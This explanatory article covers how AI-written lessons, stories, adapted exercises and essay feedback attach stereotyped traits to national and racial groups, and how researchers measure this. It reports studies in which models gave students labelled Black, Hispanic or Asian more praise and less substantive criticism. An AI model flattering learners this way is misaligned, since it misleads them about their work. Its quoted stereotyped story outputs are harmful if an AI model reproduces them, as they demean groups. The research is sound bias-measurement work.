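# Stereotyped attributes given to national and racial groups in AI-written educational content, and how they are measured

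## When a lesson attaches traits to groups

Large language models, or models for short, are AI systems that write text in response to a request, called a prompt. Teachers and education companies use them to draft lessons, stories, quizzes and feedback on pupils' work. Many of these texts describe people, such as the hero of a bedtime story or a successful student used as an example in a lesson. Researchers have found that the qualities AI-written texts give people often vary with the person's nationality, race or gender, and they have developed ways to measure how much.

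An AI-written lesson for training online tutors, "Profiles of Student Success: Inspiring Stories Across Diverse Backgrounds", describes six students with six national backgrounds. In *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three annotators list the words that described each student, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o make its own list. The two lists largely agree. The researchers wanted such lists as input for an embedding test, which measures how close group words and descriptive words are in meaning.

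| Student | Background | Annotators' list | Further entries in GPT-4o's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Wei | Chinese | precision, commitment, academic achievement, discipline, methodical | long-term goals |
| Aisha Mohammed | Nigerian | resilience, creativity, empowerment, innovation, resourcefulness | breaking traditional norms |
| Michael Jensen | German | practicality, technical expertise, hands-on, vocational training, applied learning | practical skills |
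| Sarah Thompson | American | independence, empathy, advocacy, creativity, leadership, social consciousness | entrepreneurial, individualism |
| Carlos Ramirez | Mexican | talent, perseverance, discipline, analytical, structured environment | natural ability |
| Priya Patel | Indian-American | cultural heritage, innovation, holistic, responsibility, adaptability | tradition, modern medical practices |

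Most of these entries are attributes, meaning traits, abilities, roles or achievements that a text gives to a person or group. They are short labels, so "methodical" may stand for a whole sentence about how Li Wei studies.

Nearly every trait in the lesson is a compliment, so a teacher reading the profiles one at a time would find little to remove. Comparing the profiles shows that many of the traits match familiar national stereotypes. Only the American is credited with leadership, while the German gets vocational training and the Chinese student gets academic achievement. The Nigerian gets resilience, which implies hardship to overcome, and "breaking traditional norms", which presupposes that norms were holding her back. But the match is not perfect. Carlos Ramirez and Li Wei are both described as disciplined, Aisha Mohammed and Sarah Thompson are both described as creative, and "analytical"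 is not a common stereotype of Mexican students.

### Why one profile looks harmless

A disciplined Chinese student is a believable character, and many such students exist. Why might it be a problem to write about one?

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping language as language that treats the members of a group as similar to one another and different from members of other groups, and treats a trait as a sign of really belonging to the group. A sentence about Li Wei's discipline does none of this by itself, since it concerns one person. But the lesson has exactly one student per background, so Li Wei is its only evidence of what Chinese students are like, and the other five profiles provide the contrast with other groups.

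Because the lesson has only one student per background, it also cannot show whether the model that wrote it regularly links certain traits to certain groups. Finding out requires counting traits across many stories. In a hypothetical check, someone collects 100 stories from a model, 25 each about a Chinese, a Nigerian, a German and an American pupil, and records which traits each pupil is given.

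| Attribute | Chinese (25) | Nigerian (25) | German (25) | American (25) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disciplined | 18 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 38 |
| resilient | 5 | 17 | 4 | 7 | 33 |
| leads the group | 3 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 27 |

The stories describe 18 of the 25 Chinese pupils (72%) as disciplined, compared with 20 of the 75 others (27%). This difference is visible only across the whole set of stories, since some Chinese pupils are not described this way and some other pupils are. In the bottom row, American pupils lead in 56% of their stories and the rest in 17%. Without a count, this gap is even easier to miss, because a story in which a Chinese pupil works hard and somebody else takes charge contains nothing false or rude.

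A single comparison is weak evidence either way. At these rates, a reviewer who draws one Chinese and one American story at random will find a disciplined Chinese pupil and an American without that attribute in 0.72 × 0.80 = 58% of draws. In the other 42%, the contrast is missing and the model looks fine. If the model instead described pupils in every group as disciplined at the overall rate of 38%, the contrast would still appear by chance in 0.38 × 0.62 = 24% of draws. "Profiles of Student Success" amounts to one draw per background, so it is a reason to count attributes across many stories but little more.

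The count establishes an association, meaning that an attribute appears more often with one group than with others. A stereotype, by contrast, is a generalised belief about a social group that people apply to its members because they belong to it. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) adds that stereotypes are necessarily well known in their setting. If a model made most of its Portuguese pupils chess players, that would be a strong association but, as far as anyone knows, not a stereotype. The association between Chinese pupils and discipline matches a stereotype that was circulating long before the model existed.

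It is also a positive stereotype, one that sounds like praise. Some definitions count only negative beliefs. Corvi and colleagues also count neutral beliefs and positive ones, such as the model minority myth, the belief that certain minorities succeed through exceptional diligence. The wider definition is more useful for educational content because a check for insults alone would pass every row of the students' table.

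### Two neighbouring problems

A lesson can also treat a group badly by leaving it out, which researchers usually call erasure. In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) collected 310 civics lesson plans from the 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The prompts asked for a lesson, or a "highly interactive" lesson, on each topic of the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. The plans rarely introduced diverse perspectives. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a paper on ageing in AI-written fiction, cites earlier work in which stories with no specified identities often left out minoritised groups or gave them subordinate roles.

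A group's absence from a lesson is only sometimes an omission in this sense. Six profiles cannot cover the world, so the tutor-training lesson is not at fault for lacking a Bolivian. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions. The text must be of a kind that ought to reflect what is missing, and there must be a better version that does less to repeat an unjust social or historical pattern. A lesson on westward expansion in the United States that leaves out Indigenous people meets both conditions, but a lesson on photosynthesis that leaves them out does not. It is often hard to say what the better version would contain. An earlier measure took how often a model completed "I am from" with each country's name and compared it with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues criticise this measure, pointing out that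 it is unclear why population should be the right standard.

Stereotyping overstates the differences between groups, while erasure, as Corvi and colleagues define it, makes the social world look simpler or more uniform than it is. An editor who deletes every nationality from the tutor-training lesson may therefore replace stereotyping with erasure.

Unequal service means that a model helps some learners less well than others, regardless of who appears in the text. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models, including GPT-4o, for feedback on the same 600 eighth-grade essays and changed only a line about the student. When the line gave the student's race as Black, Hispanic or Asian, or mentioned a learning disability or English-learner status, the feedback often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. Half of the essays were about a landform on Mars,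 so feedback on them need not describe any group of people, and a search of the comments for stereotyped characters would have found none.

It is less clear which learners get worse service. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2025) tested nine models on more than 17,000 educational explanations and compared characteristics including national origin. By its measures, bias was greatest for income and disability and lowest for sex and race.

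### Gender, nationality and race

Peng and colleagues looked for gender, national and racial bias in their lessons. Gender is the easiest of these to vary cleanly, because changing one word in the prompt is enough. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, varying whether the story was for a daughter or a son, and analysed 62,873 of the stories. Stories for sons were higher in agency (acting, deciding, getting things done) and lower in communion (warmth and care for others). The prompts varied the gender of the child hearing the story, which shows that a group can shape a text even when no character belongs to it.

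Nationality and race are harder to separate. Nationality is a tie to a country, while race is a social category that people assign mostly by ancestry and appearance. "Nigerian" and "Black" often describe the same person, but most Black people are not Nigerian, and a model may treat the two words quite differently. Racial labels also group nationalities together. "The student is Asian", one of the lines Tan and colleagues used, would cover both Li Wei and Priya Patel, whose lists in the tutor-training lesson have no entry in common. A checker who counted by race would combine precision and method with heritage and holistic medicine, and might miss both patterns. "American" has the opposite problem because it covers every race. The lesson calls Sarah Thompson simply "American" but gives Priya Patel a hyphenated American label.

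A cue is anything that signals a person's group. For each student, Peng and colleagues listed the country, the nationality word and the personal name together, such as China, Chinese and Li Wei. A name can signal more than nationality, or leave nationality unclear. "Aisha Mohammed" suggests a woman from a Muslim family, and possibly a Nigerian, while "Michael Jensen" could just as easily be a Dane. If a cue explains why Sarah Thompson is described as empathetic, it may be "Sarah" rather than "American".

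Names seem to be weaker cues than explicit labels of race or gender. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same shifts in language appeared, but they were smaller and less consistent. Tests that use only names may therefore miss some of the shifts that labels cause, and tests that use labels may overstate the shifts a teacher would see after typing in only a first name.

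### How a model picks up these links

Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, including textbooks, essays and online forums, until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model writes by repeating that prediction. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) describe this process in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies. They report that models link names, dialects and other identity markers with particular traits and occupations, often in ways that reflect the dominant culture.

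A language model can produce stereotypes just by predicting the next word. Suppose that in the training text the phrase "a student from China, known for her" precedes "discipline" more often than the same phrase with "Brazil" does. The model then gives "discipline" a higher probability after the Chinese version. If it writes that word, its later predictions depend partly on it, so it becomes more likely to mention precision and long hours of study too. A small difference in the probability of one word can thus shape a whole character, even if no sentence in the training text is false or hostile. Some of the patterns resemble human behaviour. Tan and colleagues cite research on teachers, especially white teachers, who overpraise minority students and hold back criticism for fear of appearing racist.

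This general explanation doesn't trace Li Wei's discipline to any particular source. Delikoura and colleagues note how difficult it is to follow a model from a given input to a given output. The wording of the request may also matter. A writer, human or machine, who is asked for a lesson about success "across diverse backgrounds" has a reason to make each background relevant to the story, and the easiest way to do that is to use a national trait.

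### How many teachers prepare materials with AI

About six in ten American teachers use AI in their work. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 545 teachers in April and May, found that 62% did, and *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reported 59% for the last school year, based on Gallup's polling. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (Langreo, 2026) gives the EdWeek Research Center's figures as 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. By November 2026, use had held steady for a year, according to *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026).

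Fewer teachers use AI to make materials for pupils to read. Of the users in the Ipsos survey, 69% had created study guides, quizzes or classroom materials with AI (about 43% of all teachers), 52% had written or planned lessons with it (32%), and 15% had used it for grading or written feedback (9%). Only 23% of teachers said their school had a formal policy on teachers' use of AI.

Teachers' use of AI varies widely outside the United States. The OECD (2025) found that one in three teachers used AI for work, but around three-quarters did in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Among users, 69% generated lesson plans. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports, from Teacher Tapp polling, that only 12% of teachers in England had never used AI for schoolwork by late 2025, and that 54% of those who had used it had done so for lesson planning. But just 14% of teachers had planned their most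 recent lesson with AI, nearly all of them only in part. The 14% figure is probably the best guide to how often teachers plan ordinary lessons with AI, since the others count anyone who has ever tried it for the task.

### The steps of a check

To check such material, a checker first collects texts, either from lessons already in use or by sending a model many prompts, and then lists the people in each text and their attributes. *StereoTales* (2026), for example, generates stories from 36 everyday scenarios and has models record the characters' demographic attributes from fixed lists, with "unknown" always available. The checker then compares the groups and judges whether any difference matches a stereotype and could matter to learners. If so, the checker revises the text or the prompt and repeats the comparison.

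## What AI-written texts say about national groups

Several research teams have collected enough texts to compare nationalities, and they found that naming a nationality in the prompt changes what models write. The clearest changes are in scenery, names, income and work. There is less evidence that models assign personality traits by nationality, as the tutor-training lesson seemed to do.

### From insults to politeness

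Early models often produced openly insulting text about national groups. Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening "The French people are" and its equivalent for 192 other nationalities, and collected 100 continuations of each. They scored the results with a word-list program that rates text from -1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). Continuations about the French averaged 0.375, and those about the South Sudanese averaged -0.728. The most common adjectives for the South Sudanese included "illegal", "dead", "desperate" and "poor". GPT-2's text was also far more negative than press articles from or about South Sudan, which averaged 0.169.

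By 2023, insults had mostly disappeared. In *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024) asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, about the people of 195 countries in Chinese and English. Nearly all the answers were positive, and they were much more positive than GPT-2's stories. But when three linguists compared the Chinese answers without seeing the country names, they still judged those about African countries less friendly than the rest. Texts about richer and happier countries were friendlier. However, the linguists were judging answers to a question about what stereotypes people hold, so the answers partly described prejudices because the question asked for them.

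A search for hostile words finds little in recent AI-written texts. Later studies instead look at what friendly stories have in common and how they differ.

### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories in January 2025, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with "Norwegian" replaced by "Angolan", "American" and so on.

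The stories use predictable national symbols, such as fjords in the Norwegian stories and an olive tree in nearly all the Palestinian ones. Titles are also repetitive, with 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories called "The Whispering Pines" and 23 of the 50 American titles beginning with "The Last Train".

Apart from the symbols, Rettberg and Wigers found the same plot almost everywhere. The main character lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city. The place is losing its traditions, young people or old buildings. The character organises a festival or something similar, the community revives, and the character stays. In a Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the heroine teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some Indian characters leave their village to get an education, but many of them return.

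Comparing groups with one another cannot detect this pattern, unlike the stereotype of the disciplined Chinese student. Suppose that 45 of 50 Norwegian stories and 45 of 50 Ghanaian stories end with a revived festival. Both rates are 90%, so the comparison shows no association. Repeating it for the other 234 countries would not help, because all the rates are alike.

To detect sameness, a checker has to compare the model's stories with an outside source, such as stories written by people in each country. If 10% of those end with a revived festival, then a rate of 90% in the model's stories is far too high for both Norway and Ghana. Sameness of plot is closer to erasure than to stereotyping, and removing stereotypes does not fix it. An editor can take the fjords and the discipline out of a story, but the plot will remain, and the Norwegian and Ghanaian stories will be even harder to tell apart.

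How many of the stories follow this plot is uncertain, because Rettberg and Wigers did not read them all and give no count. Rettberg read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled those from many other countries, finding little new after the first ten from each. They tested one model with essentially one prompt, and they ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. Its wording did affect the output in other ways. They included the word "potential" because gpt-4o-mini had tended to summarise existing novels without it, and when they later left it out, most stories came back in the country's own language. Asking for "a Norwegian story" also encourages the model to include fjords, which asking for a story about a girl in Bergen might not do.

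### Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories

Close readings show that in the typical Norwegian story, a young woman called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin walks into the forest and meets a guardian spirit. The spirit warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she restores the balance by organising the village or by coming to terms with herself. The details look like a foreigner's view of Norway. Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Bergen, point out that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today and that forests of towering pines seldom stand beside fjords.

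Rettberg and Wigers also think the plot is foreign. In Norway's best-known folktales, Askeladden, the "Ash Lad", leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half a kingdom. Unlike the protagonist of the generated plot, he does not return home to organise anything. The generated plot looks more like an American television film. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark channel films, in which 40% had a heroine returning to the small town where she grew up. The similarity is suggestive, but old folktales are a poor sample of what Norwegians write now, and nobody has traced the plot to its source in the training data.

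The Palestinian and Israeli stories both feature olive trees and community events but differ in who causes the trouble. In one Palestinian story, Israeli soldiers attack a group of young men beside an olive grove. The village responds with marches, tree-planting and a festival, and the soldiers come back. In another, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp, where they paint murals and hold vigils until a peace agreement lets them go home. The characters "stand firm" and "stand together", whereas in Norwegian stories "stand" mostly refers to physical position.

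In most of the Israeli stories, the main character has one Jewish and one Arab parent or befriends an Arab neighbour. War is in the background, and the opponents are masked individuals who want to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. These stories reduce the conflict to wrongdoing by neighbours and businessmen, whereas the opponent in the Palestinian stories can be an army.

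A checker who listed only the main characters' attributes would probably miss this difference, which is in the villains. The main characters of both groups would come out as hopeful, peaceful and attached to the land. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that the stories are so mild because developers filtered out violent text or because of later safety training, but they could not test either explanation.

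### Bedtime stories from 28 nationalities of parent

Children's stories are closer to classroom material. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,531 bedtime stories from GPT-4o and two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. The prompts identified the parent, as in "I am a Nigerian mother. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." For each of 28 nationalities, each model wrote five stories for every pairing of mother, father or parent with daughter, son or child, which gave 135 stories per nationality. Other prompts gave the parent's ethnicity or religion instead of nationality, or none of the three. Two annotators recorded the settings and the main characters' attributes in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o did the same for the rest.

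Nationality strongly affected where the stories were set. Mountains were the setting in 134 of the 135 Tajik stories, and deserts in 61% of the Egyptian and 53% of the Sudanese ones. Tajikistan is mountainous, so no single story is wrong, but a Tajik child who heard all of them would hear almost none set elsewhere. Villages were common for nearly all nationalities, including in 82% of Nigerian, 82% of Japanese and 78% of German stories, so a village setting alone is weak evidence of how a model treats poorer countries.

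The effect on the main characters' personalities was much smaller. Rooein and colleagues measured the correlation between each word and each group, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. In the text of the stories, "desert" had a correlation of 0.28 with Middle Eastern parents, and "dragon" had one of 0.22 with Asian parents. Among the main characters' attributes, the strongest correlations were 0.10, for "wise" with African parents and "pure" with Asian parents. "Friendly" had a correlation of 0.07 with European parents. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation.

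Rooein and colleagues conclude that stories about non-Western children emphasise heritage, tradition and family far more than stories about Western children. Their word lists support this better for ethnic and religious minorities, many of whose members live in Western countries, than for foreign nationalities. "Heritage" had a correlation of 0.38 with African-American parents and 0.48 with Jewish parents, "tradition" 0.42 with Jewish parents, and "family" 0.25 with Latino parents. None of the three words is among the leading attributes for any group of nationalities. Heritage and tradition also do not reliably distinguish non-Western characters, because many of gpt-4o-mini's American stories were almost entirely about these themes.

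Rooein and colleagues apparently counted stories from prompts without a nationality as American, British or Italian, which matters when comparing nationalities. The published percentages for settings fit a total of 135 stories each for 25 of the 28 nationalities, but 720 each for Americans, Britons and Italians. The extra 585 stories for each of these three add up to 1,755, exactly the number that the prompts without a nationality should have produced.

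The extra stories counted under three nationalities could create differences between Western and non-Western countries that the models did not produce. Magical places are the setting in 40% of the "American" stories and 9% of the German ones, but they are also the setting in 74% of stories for white parents and 62% of those for atheists, and those stories may be among the extra ones. The three affected nationalities also appear to have the most varied stories, as would be expected from a mixture of prompts. The figures for Egypt and Tajikistan are not affected, but any comparison that includes the three affected nationalities needs recalculating from the 135 stories that belong to each.

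Rooein and colleagues also report that girls' stories had 55.26% more attributes about appearance than boys' stories, or about 155 for every 100 in boys' stories.

### Income, schooling and work

Stories also give their characters a social position. In *Biased Tales*, poverty appeared most often in stories for Filipino parents (13% of them). *StereoTales* covers social position on a much larger scale, with about 650,000 stories from 23 models in 10 languages.

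Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a religion, an income level or a region of origin, and put the character in one of the 36 scenarios, which run from a family dinner to an arrest for drunk driving. With 79 possible facts, each model wrote 2,844 stories of about 200 words in each language. The researchers then looked for other facts that appeared with the fixed one at least twice as often as expected if the two were unrelated. They found 1,580 such associations across all the models and languages, and a British panel rated about 15% of these as harmful stereotypes. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations and around 200 others.

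The panel rated all the associations below as harmful. In the first row, the prompt asked for a character with a low income and the model made that character an immigrant, not the other way around.

| Fact fixed by the prompt | Fact the models added too often | Models, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| low income | immigrant | 6 |
| low income | from sub-Saharan Africa | 3 |
| from sub-Saharan Africa | works in agriculture | 2 |
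| from Oceania | basic education | 4 |
| from South-Eastern Asia | basic education | 1 |
| basic education | from Northern Africa | 1 |
| works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 |
| Jewish | works in business, finance or law | 9 |

Associations with regions are less widespread than some of the others. No more than four of the 23 models produced any one of the regional associations in the table, while all 23 linked low income with basic education and 12 gave finance workers a Jewish identity too often. Some associations run against the stereotype. Six models made sub-Saharan African characters scientists, engineers or other technical workers unusually often. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, also made low-income characters sub-Saharan African unusually often, so checking in only one direction would give a misleading picture of it.

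More capable models did no better. Among the 21 models with a public rating based on users' preferences, those with higher ratings tended to have slightly more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48). With so few models, this is only weak evidence that capability makes the problem worse, but it gives no reason to expect a stronger model to fix it. Models that score well on an older kind of bias test can also still produce stereotypes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, but still made low-income characters immigrants too often.

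*StereoTales* sorts origins into 11 world regions, so it cannot distinguish Chinese characters from Japanese ones. Its fixed list of facts contains no personality traits, so it could not have found the disciplined Chinese student, however often models wrote about one. The prompts also asked for stories that reveal the character's background, including housing, immigration status and schooling. An ordinary request for a reading passage would probably produce fewer such details.

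### The language of the prompt

Changing the language of the prompt changes where the characters in the stories come from. Of the characters whose origin was clear, 84% came from Southern Asia when the prompt was in Hindi, and 78% came from Europe when it was in Ukrainian. In English, most came from Latin America (37%) or North America (33%). In Portuguese, 80% came from Latin America and only 3% from Europe, so a teacher in Lisbon who asked for stories in Portuguese would get very few characters from Portugal.

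It also changes which groups the models stereotype. The *StereoTales* researchers chose in advance, for each language, a majority group and several groups that are minorities among its speakers. They then compared the number of harmful associations about each group in that language with the number the same model produced in other languages. For regions of origin, these were the clear changes:

| Prompt language | Commonest origin of characters | More harmful associations about | Fewer harmful associations about |
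|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin America, 37% | Latin Americans, South Asians | |
| French | Europe, 31% | sub-Saharan Africans | |
| Italian | Europe, 59% | sub-Saharan Africans | |
| Dutch | Europe, 47% | Middle Easterners | |
| Chinese | Eastern Asia, 47% | South-East Asians | |
| Hindi | Southern Asia, 84% | | South Asians |
| Portuguese | Latin America, 80% | | Latin Americans |

With English prompts, the typical model produced between two and three more harmful associations about Latin Americans than it did in other languages, often describing Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. This is the largest increase in the table, and the others are all of fewer than two associations per model. With Portuguese prompts, the typical model produced slightly fewer harmful associations about Latin Americans.

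Models take on the prejudices of the language they are writing in less consistently than the researchers suggest when they compare them to chameleons. Of the 26 comparisons about minorities (including religious minorities) that had enough data, seven showed a clear increase, four a clear decrease and fifteen no clear change. Associations about Muslims did not clearly increase in any language.

Three of the four decreases concern Christians, who are a minority among speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The models produced more harmful associations about Christians in the languages where Christians are the majority, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They attribute this to who the Christian characters were. In the English stories, 46% of them came from Latin America, 48% were immigrants and 78% had a low income. "Christian" had become a cue for a poor Latin American migrant.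 The associations were about poverty and schooling and were not particularly religious, so a check for stereotypes about one group can pick up stereotypes about another.

An English-only check is not enough for a school that teaches in several languages, because about half the harmful associations a given model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages.

### Exercises adapted to a country

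Teachers also use models to adapt existing exercises for pupils in another country. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) told Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a primary-school teacher in India, Pakistan or Italy, translating 60 English maths word problems and adapting them to the pupils' culture. The three models produced 1,260 adapted problems across seven target languages. One Sicilian version changed Sharon's name to Carmela and her dollars to euros, but kept the tooth fairy.

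Suchdev and Lovato recorded how three models treated 6,489 items such as names, foods, places and currencies. All three treated an item the same way, for example by keeping it or swapping it for a local one, in 62.5% of cases. They chose the same replacement in only 33.5%. How a maths exercise depicts Italy or Pakistan therefore depends a good deal on which model the teacher used.

The adapted problems also had less variety than the originals. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety by entropy, which is high when many different names or foods appear about equally often and low when a few dominate. Entropy fell for all 21 combinations of model and language. Some fall was likely anyway, because they had picked the originals to cover as many kinds of cultural item as possible. They also compared items after translating them back into English with Google Translate, which may turn two different local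 words into the same English one. Still, the result resembles the repeated titles and village festivals in gpt-4o-mini's stories.

Some adaptations were wrong. Problems in Bengali for pupils in India used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh, apparently because the language was a stronger cue than the country specified in the prompt. In other problems, an Easter egg hunt became an activity for Eid. A teacher who knows the pupils would catch either mistake, but the loss of variety shows only across many exercises. Less visible assumptions, such as the American system of school grades, often remained when the names and foods changed.

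Language teaching raises a related problem, because learners may take a model's English as a neutral standard. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) finds traces of the assigned nationality in the internal calculations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when it writes academic English in the role of a British or Chinese author. The study warns that engineering students who ask for help with their English may get the model's statistical picture of how British or Chinese academics write, and that a teacher reading the result would not notice. Whether these traces affect the wording is still untested, and testing it would require altering them and seeing whether the text changes.

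## What AI-written texts say about racial groups

Unlike the work on national groups, studies of race focus on which characters need help and which give it, and on how a model writes to learners when the prompt states their race. Nearly all use American racial categories. The most detailed studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, which newer models have since replaced.

### Star students and struggling students

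For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. The prompts were open-ended, meaning they named no racial group and left the model to choose who appeared. Some prompts were about work or personal relationships, and the rest covered 15 school subjects. Each subject had two prompts, one for a story about a single student who excels in it and one for a story about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". Each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt, which gives 75,000 school stories of each kind.

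Most characters had only a first name, so the researchers inferred race mainly from voter records in which people state their own. In the stories about a single student, at least 71% of each model's characters were White by this measure, compared with about 59% of the American population. Adding a struggling student brought many more minority names into the stories, usually in the struggling role. These are the counts for some common names, for all five models together:

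| Name | Group | Single student | Star | Struggling | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | Latino | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Latino | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Priya | Asian | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
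| Hiroshi | Asian | 0 | 0 | 36 | undefined |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 0 | 134 | undefined |

The last column shows what Shieh and colleagues call the subordination ratio, which is a group's (or a name's) share of the characters in the weaker role divided by its share in the stronger role. A ratio of 1 means the group is equally common in both roles, and a higher ratio means it is more common in the weaker one. Juan is the name of 2,213 of the 75,000 struggling students (2.95%) and 12 of the 75,000 star students (0.016%), so its ratio is about 184. Each story has one student in each role, so dividing the counts gives the same answer.

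The ratio doesn't measure how common a name is. Maria's ratio is a fifth of Juan's, but Maria is the struggling student in about 18% of the stories and Juan in 3%. A child who read many of these stories would often see Maria struggling. Anyone reporting a ratio like this should give the two percentages beside it.

In the stories about school, Amari and Priya are the only common minority names that appear more often as star students than as struggling ones. Only PaLM 2 produced these favourable stories, and it used Amari repeatedly. In the stories about work, however, Priya has the weaker role 490 times and never the stronger one.

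A name that one model uses very often can hide the pattern for a whole group. Together, Jamal and Amari are stars 1,291 times and strugglers 213 times, or 0.16 strugglers per star, which would suggest that the models favoured Black students. Without Amari, there are 5.3 strugglers per star, which suggests the opposite. A checker therefore needs to look at the results for each model and each name before combining them.

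### Where ratios above 1,000 come from

The highest ratio that Shieh and colleagues single out, 1,308.6, is for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. In an extended abstract of October 2025, they give a simpler example from Claude, which made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once.

Claude's ratio of 1,380 to 1 is imprecise because it rests on a single story in which Juan is the star. One more such story would have halved the ratio to 690. A single occurrence is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 occurrences per batch of the same size, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 250 to 55,000. The ratio of 184 for all five models is more precise because it rests on 12 stories, but by the same reasoning it could be anywhere from about 105 to 360.

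The ratio is undefined when a name has a count of zero in the stronger role. Shieh and colleagues handle these cases with Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to the counts. Adding 1 to both of Ahmed's counts gives a ratio of 135, while adding 0.5 gives 269. The choice of constant is a convention, so neither ratio means much. The solid finding is that these models wrote about struggling students called Juan or Ahmed hundreds or thousands of times and hardly ever wrote about a star student with either name. The abstract's phrase "thousands of times more likely" is more precise than such small counts allow.

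### A newcomer who struggles with her own language

Shieh and colleagues also read a subset of the stories to identify stereotypes. The most common one for Latino, Asian and Middle Eastern characters was the "perpetual foreigner", the belief that members of certain minorities remain outsiders however long they or their families have lived in a country.

In a story by Claude 2.0, John is the best student in Spanish class. He notices that Maria, who recently moved from Mexico, is struggling to read and write Spanish, although it is her first language. He tutors her before and after school until she excels, and he is glad to have given something back. The plot is odd because Maria would be the obvious person to help John. The story presents being foreign as reason enough for her to struggle, even in the one subject where it should help her, and it attributes her success to John's patience.

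The prompt's wording may have contributed to this. It attaches "American" to the star student and doesn't specify where the struggling student comes from, so a model could infer that the struggling student is foreign. The school ratios fit this explanation fairly well, because Juan's is far higher than Jamal's, and Jamal is a familiar name among Black Americans. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Jamal also has the weaker role 154 times and the stronger one once in the stories about work. In one of these, a social worker called Sara rescues Jamal, an unemployed father, and nothing suggests that he comes from abroad. Moving "American" to the struggling student, or attaching it to both, would show how much the label matters.

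Indigenous Americans hardly appear. The models produced almost no first names that clearly suggest an Indigenous person, so Shieh and colleagues searched for the words "Native American" instead. Of the 109 matches, 68 mentioned Native Americans only as a historical topic students were learning about in class. When a Native American character had the stronger role in a story, they were nearly always teaching someone an old craft or hobby, such as making dreamcatchers.

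Two other studies from 2024 looked at ethnic stereotypes in models of about the same age. Priyanshu and Vijay's *The Silent Curriculum* used children's stories to compare how several models matched ethnic groups with occupations. The matches were very similar across models, with a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same pattern. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke created GlobalBias, a set of 876,000 test sentences covering 40 combinations of gender and ethnicity, and also had models write character profiles from names. Larger models wrote more stereotyped profiles, even when the prompt told them to avoid stereotypes.

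### The same essay from a Black, Hispanic, Asian or White student

In the essay-feedback experiment by Tan and colleagues, the 600 essays stayed the same and only the description of the student changed. The researchers used a log-odds test, which finds words that are disproportionately frequent in one set of texts, to compare the feedback for each minority label with the feedback for "White". These are some of the words that stood out:

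| Stated race | More frequent than for White students | Less frequent than for White students |
|---|---|---|
| Black | great, excellent, powerful, experience, systemic, stereotype, our | should, evidence, claim, unclear, spelling, grammar |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English, formal, polished, remember | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument, error |
| Asian | respect, responsibility, culture, academic, English, polished | evidence, claim, counterargument, unclear, explain |

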